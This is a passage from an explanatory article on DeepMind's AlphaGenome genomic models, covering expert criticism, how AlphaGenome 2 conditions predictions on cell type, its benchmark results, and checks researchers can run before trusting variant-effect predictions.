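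Xianghua Li of King's College London said that AlphaGenome only matches the best existing tools on each separate task, and that its main achievement is doing all the tasks at once. DeepMind's test results conflict with her assessment on some tasks. The DNM1 splicing experiment is closer to it, since SpliceAI trailed AlphaGenome there by only 0.003.

*GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* reached a similar conclusion about disease variants using ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories record whether they consider a variant harmful. Adding the scores of two older models, Pangolin for splicing and Sei for chromatin, gave better results than AlphaGenome. The two older models take a combined 10,000 letters of DNA as input, while AlphaGenome takes a million.

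GUANinE suggests that AlphaGenome's advantage on this task may come mostly from combining splicing with other signals, which anyone can do with older models. However, ClinVar is a poor test of the benefits of a million-letter input, because laboratories mostly classify variants in or near genes they already suspect. The limit on API use also confined the comparison to this one task. Unexpectedly, GUANinE found that AlphaGenome's method of turning predictions into scores improved other models.

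### The complaint about cell types

Many diseases begin in one kind of cell, so a prediction for the wrong kind may be useless even if it is accurate. Kristian Helin, who heads the Institute of Cancer Research in London, praised AlphaGenome's accuracy on overall gene expression but said that capturing regulation specific to a cell type "remains an important challenge". DeepMind itself reported a correlation of 0.57 for the first model on differences in expression between cell types, which is consistent with his assessment.

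James Lee of the Francis Crick Institute, whose group studies inflammatory bowel disease, said in *Nature*'s news coverage in November 2026 that AlphaGenome had not been hugely useful to the group. His field is hard for the model because immune cells change their behaviour when they meet an infection or inflamed tissue, and a variant may matter only in that state. The first AlphaGenome can't represent a state that is missing from its fixed list of tracks.

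Opinions differ even within the Crick. Greg Findlay, another group leader there, said in Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research* that the Atlas "looks like a great resource". But Findlay was giving a first impression two weeks after the launch, while Lee was talking about his group's own research.

### How AlphaGenome 2 takes a cell type as input

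The first model uses the same internal description of a DNA sequence for liver, brain and blood. Gayoso and colleagues avoided this by including the cell type starting in the earliest layers.

AlphaGenome 2 represents the user's chosen condition as a list of numbers, which adjust the strength of the signals passing through the network at each stage of processing. The model can therefore give a motif for a blood-cell transcription factor much more weight in a blood cell than in a neuron before combining it with the surrounding DNA.

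DeepMind also added to the bulk measurements in the training data. It included 3,977 tracks from 36 single-cell studies of humans and mice, and DNA methylation measurements for 185 human tissues and cell types. For the single-cell tracks, it summed the data from cells of each type to get a clearer signal. Some groups had already tried training on single-cell data, and others had tried giving the model a cell type as input. According to Gayoso and colleagues, neither change alone had been shown to improve predictions much over models like the first AlphaGenome.

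DeepMind trained eight teacher models and distilled them into one student, as it had done before. It then froze the student and trained a separate encoder on RNA profiles drawn from a pool of 107 million human cells. The encoder turns a cell's pattern of active genes into a condition that the student can use, so researchers can define a condition with their own cells.

### What DeepMind's tests of it show

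In the main test, which used eQTLs in immune cells, AlphaGenome 2 identified 30% of the causal variants and the fine-tuned first model identified 16%, with 90% of each model's picks correct. In a set with 100 causal variants, the new model would pick 30 of them along with about three non-causal variants, and the old one would pick 16 along with about two. The new model also outperformed specialised models that other groups had trained on the same single-cell data, and it was better at linking enhancers to their genes.

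This is a large improvement, but it still leaves 70 of the 100 variants unfound. The list of causal variants is itself uncertain, because geneticists infer it from statistics and can't always separate a causal variant from its neighbours. To find eQTLs in a cell type, researchers also need samples from many people, which no model can supply. These samples are easy to get from blood but very hard to get from a living brain. AlphaGenome 2's predictions are therefore hardest to check in cells that nobody can sample widely, where they would be most valuable.

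DeepMind's disease example is the gene ETS2 in inflammatory bowel disease. People with certain variants in a stretch of chromosome 21 that contains no protein-coding genes are more likely to develop the disease, and for years nobody knew why. In 2024, Lee's group reported that this DNA contains an enhancer that raises ETS2 activity in macrophages, a type of immune cell, and that ETS2 drives much of their inflammatory behaviour. AlphaGenome 2 reproduced the link to ETS2 after Lee's group had published it.

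The example is well chosen because it depends on picking the right cell and connecting a distant enhancer to its gene, the first model's two weak points. But like the TAL1 case, it tests whether a model can recover a known answer, and DeepMind could have looked at many known cases and shown the one that worked best. A harder test would be to publish a prediction for a risk region that nobody has explained, then edit the DNA in the right cells to check it.

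As of early December 2026, no outside group seems to have published an accuracy test of AlphaGenome 2, which had been available for less than a month. Researchers could test it without new experiments by running it on the neuron variants that Salomon and colleagues tested, using RNA profiles from the same type of neuron, and checking whether it scores higher than the first model's 0.57–0.58.

### Checks before trusting a prediction

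Once the position and reference letter are right, it helps to check whether the model works in the region of interest. If experiments have already shown that some variants near the gene are active and others are not, the researcher can score those first. If the model can't rank a promoter's known variants correctly, there is little reason to trust its score for a new variant there.

Where no such variants exist, the researcher can score a few hundred other single-letter changes at about the same distance from the same gene and see how unusual the candidate's score is among them. This makes scores from different places easier to compare, though it may not make them much more accurate. In the reporter-assay preprint, adjusting the scores this way raised the result for all variants together only from 0.56 to 0.59, an increase that could have been due to chance.

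The choice of tissue deserves a separate check. *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome*, a study of inherited colorectal cancer risk, compared the predictions for gut-related tissues with a summary over all tissues. The two agreed in direction and were similar in size, so the summary was unlikely to reflect a strong effect in an unrelated tissue. This check takes a few minutes and would reveal a result that came entirely from a tissue such as the testis, but it can't confirm that the effect is specific to the colon.

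Researchers who simulate the loss of a motif should also try removing several at once. *Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* compared simulated deletions with the effects of removing the transcription factor CEBPB from myeloma cells. According to the paper, enhancers often contain groups of motifs that work together, so deleting one may show little effect or a misleading one. This probably contributed to mismatches between the predictions and the experiment near the gene TSC22D3, according to the paper.

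Researchers can guard against errors with little effort by checking predictions against a second model, especially one trained on the right cell type. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them were trained on the same public measurements and may make the same mistakes. Researchers often learn more when the models disagree, because they can see which predictions most need an experiment.

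An AVI score can also be misread when it isn't clear whether it is raw or ranked. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for interpreting variants, reports an AVI score of 0.570 for rs6983267, a common variant linked to colorectal cancer, and takes this as a sign of high impact. If 0.570 is the ranked score, it indicates nearly the opposite, because about 88% of all possible single-letter changes score at least that high. If it is the raw score, it means little until it is converted to a rank. The system didn't use the score in its decisions, so the mistake had no effect on them. A low rank wouldn't show that the variant is harmless either, given how the AVI model treats common variants.

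The same work also gives reason for caution about asking a chatbot to explain a result. In an informal comparison, three general-purpose models, all since superseded, gave confident answers about rs6983267 that mixed what is known about the region with claims about the variant itself. None distinguished between a transcription factor that is present in a tissue and one that binds differently because of the variant. That distinction is worth insisting on in any explanation, whether a person or a model writes it.

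The final check is an experiment, and the right one depends on the prediction. For splicing, RNA from a person who carries the variant can quickly show whether the prediction is correct, if an accessible tissue expresses the gene. For a promoter, a reporter assay is a reasonable start. For a distant enhancer, a reporter assay can show that the variant changes the enhancer's activity but not which gene responds. To find that out, the researcher has to edit the variant into the chromosomes of suitable cells and measure the RNA of nearby genes.
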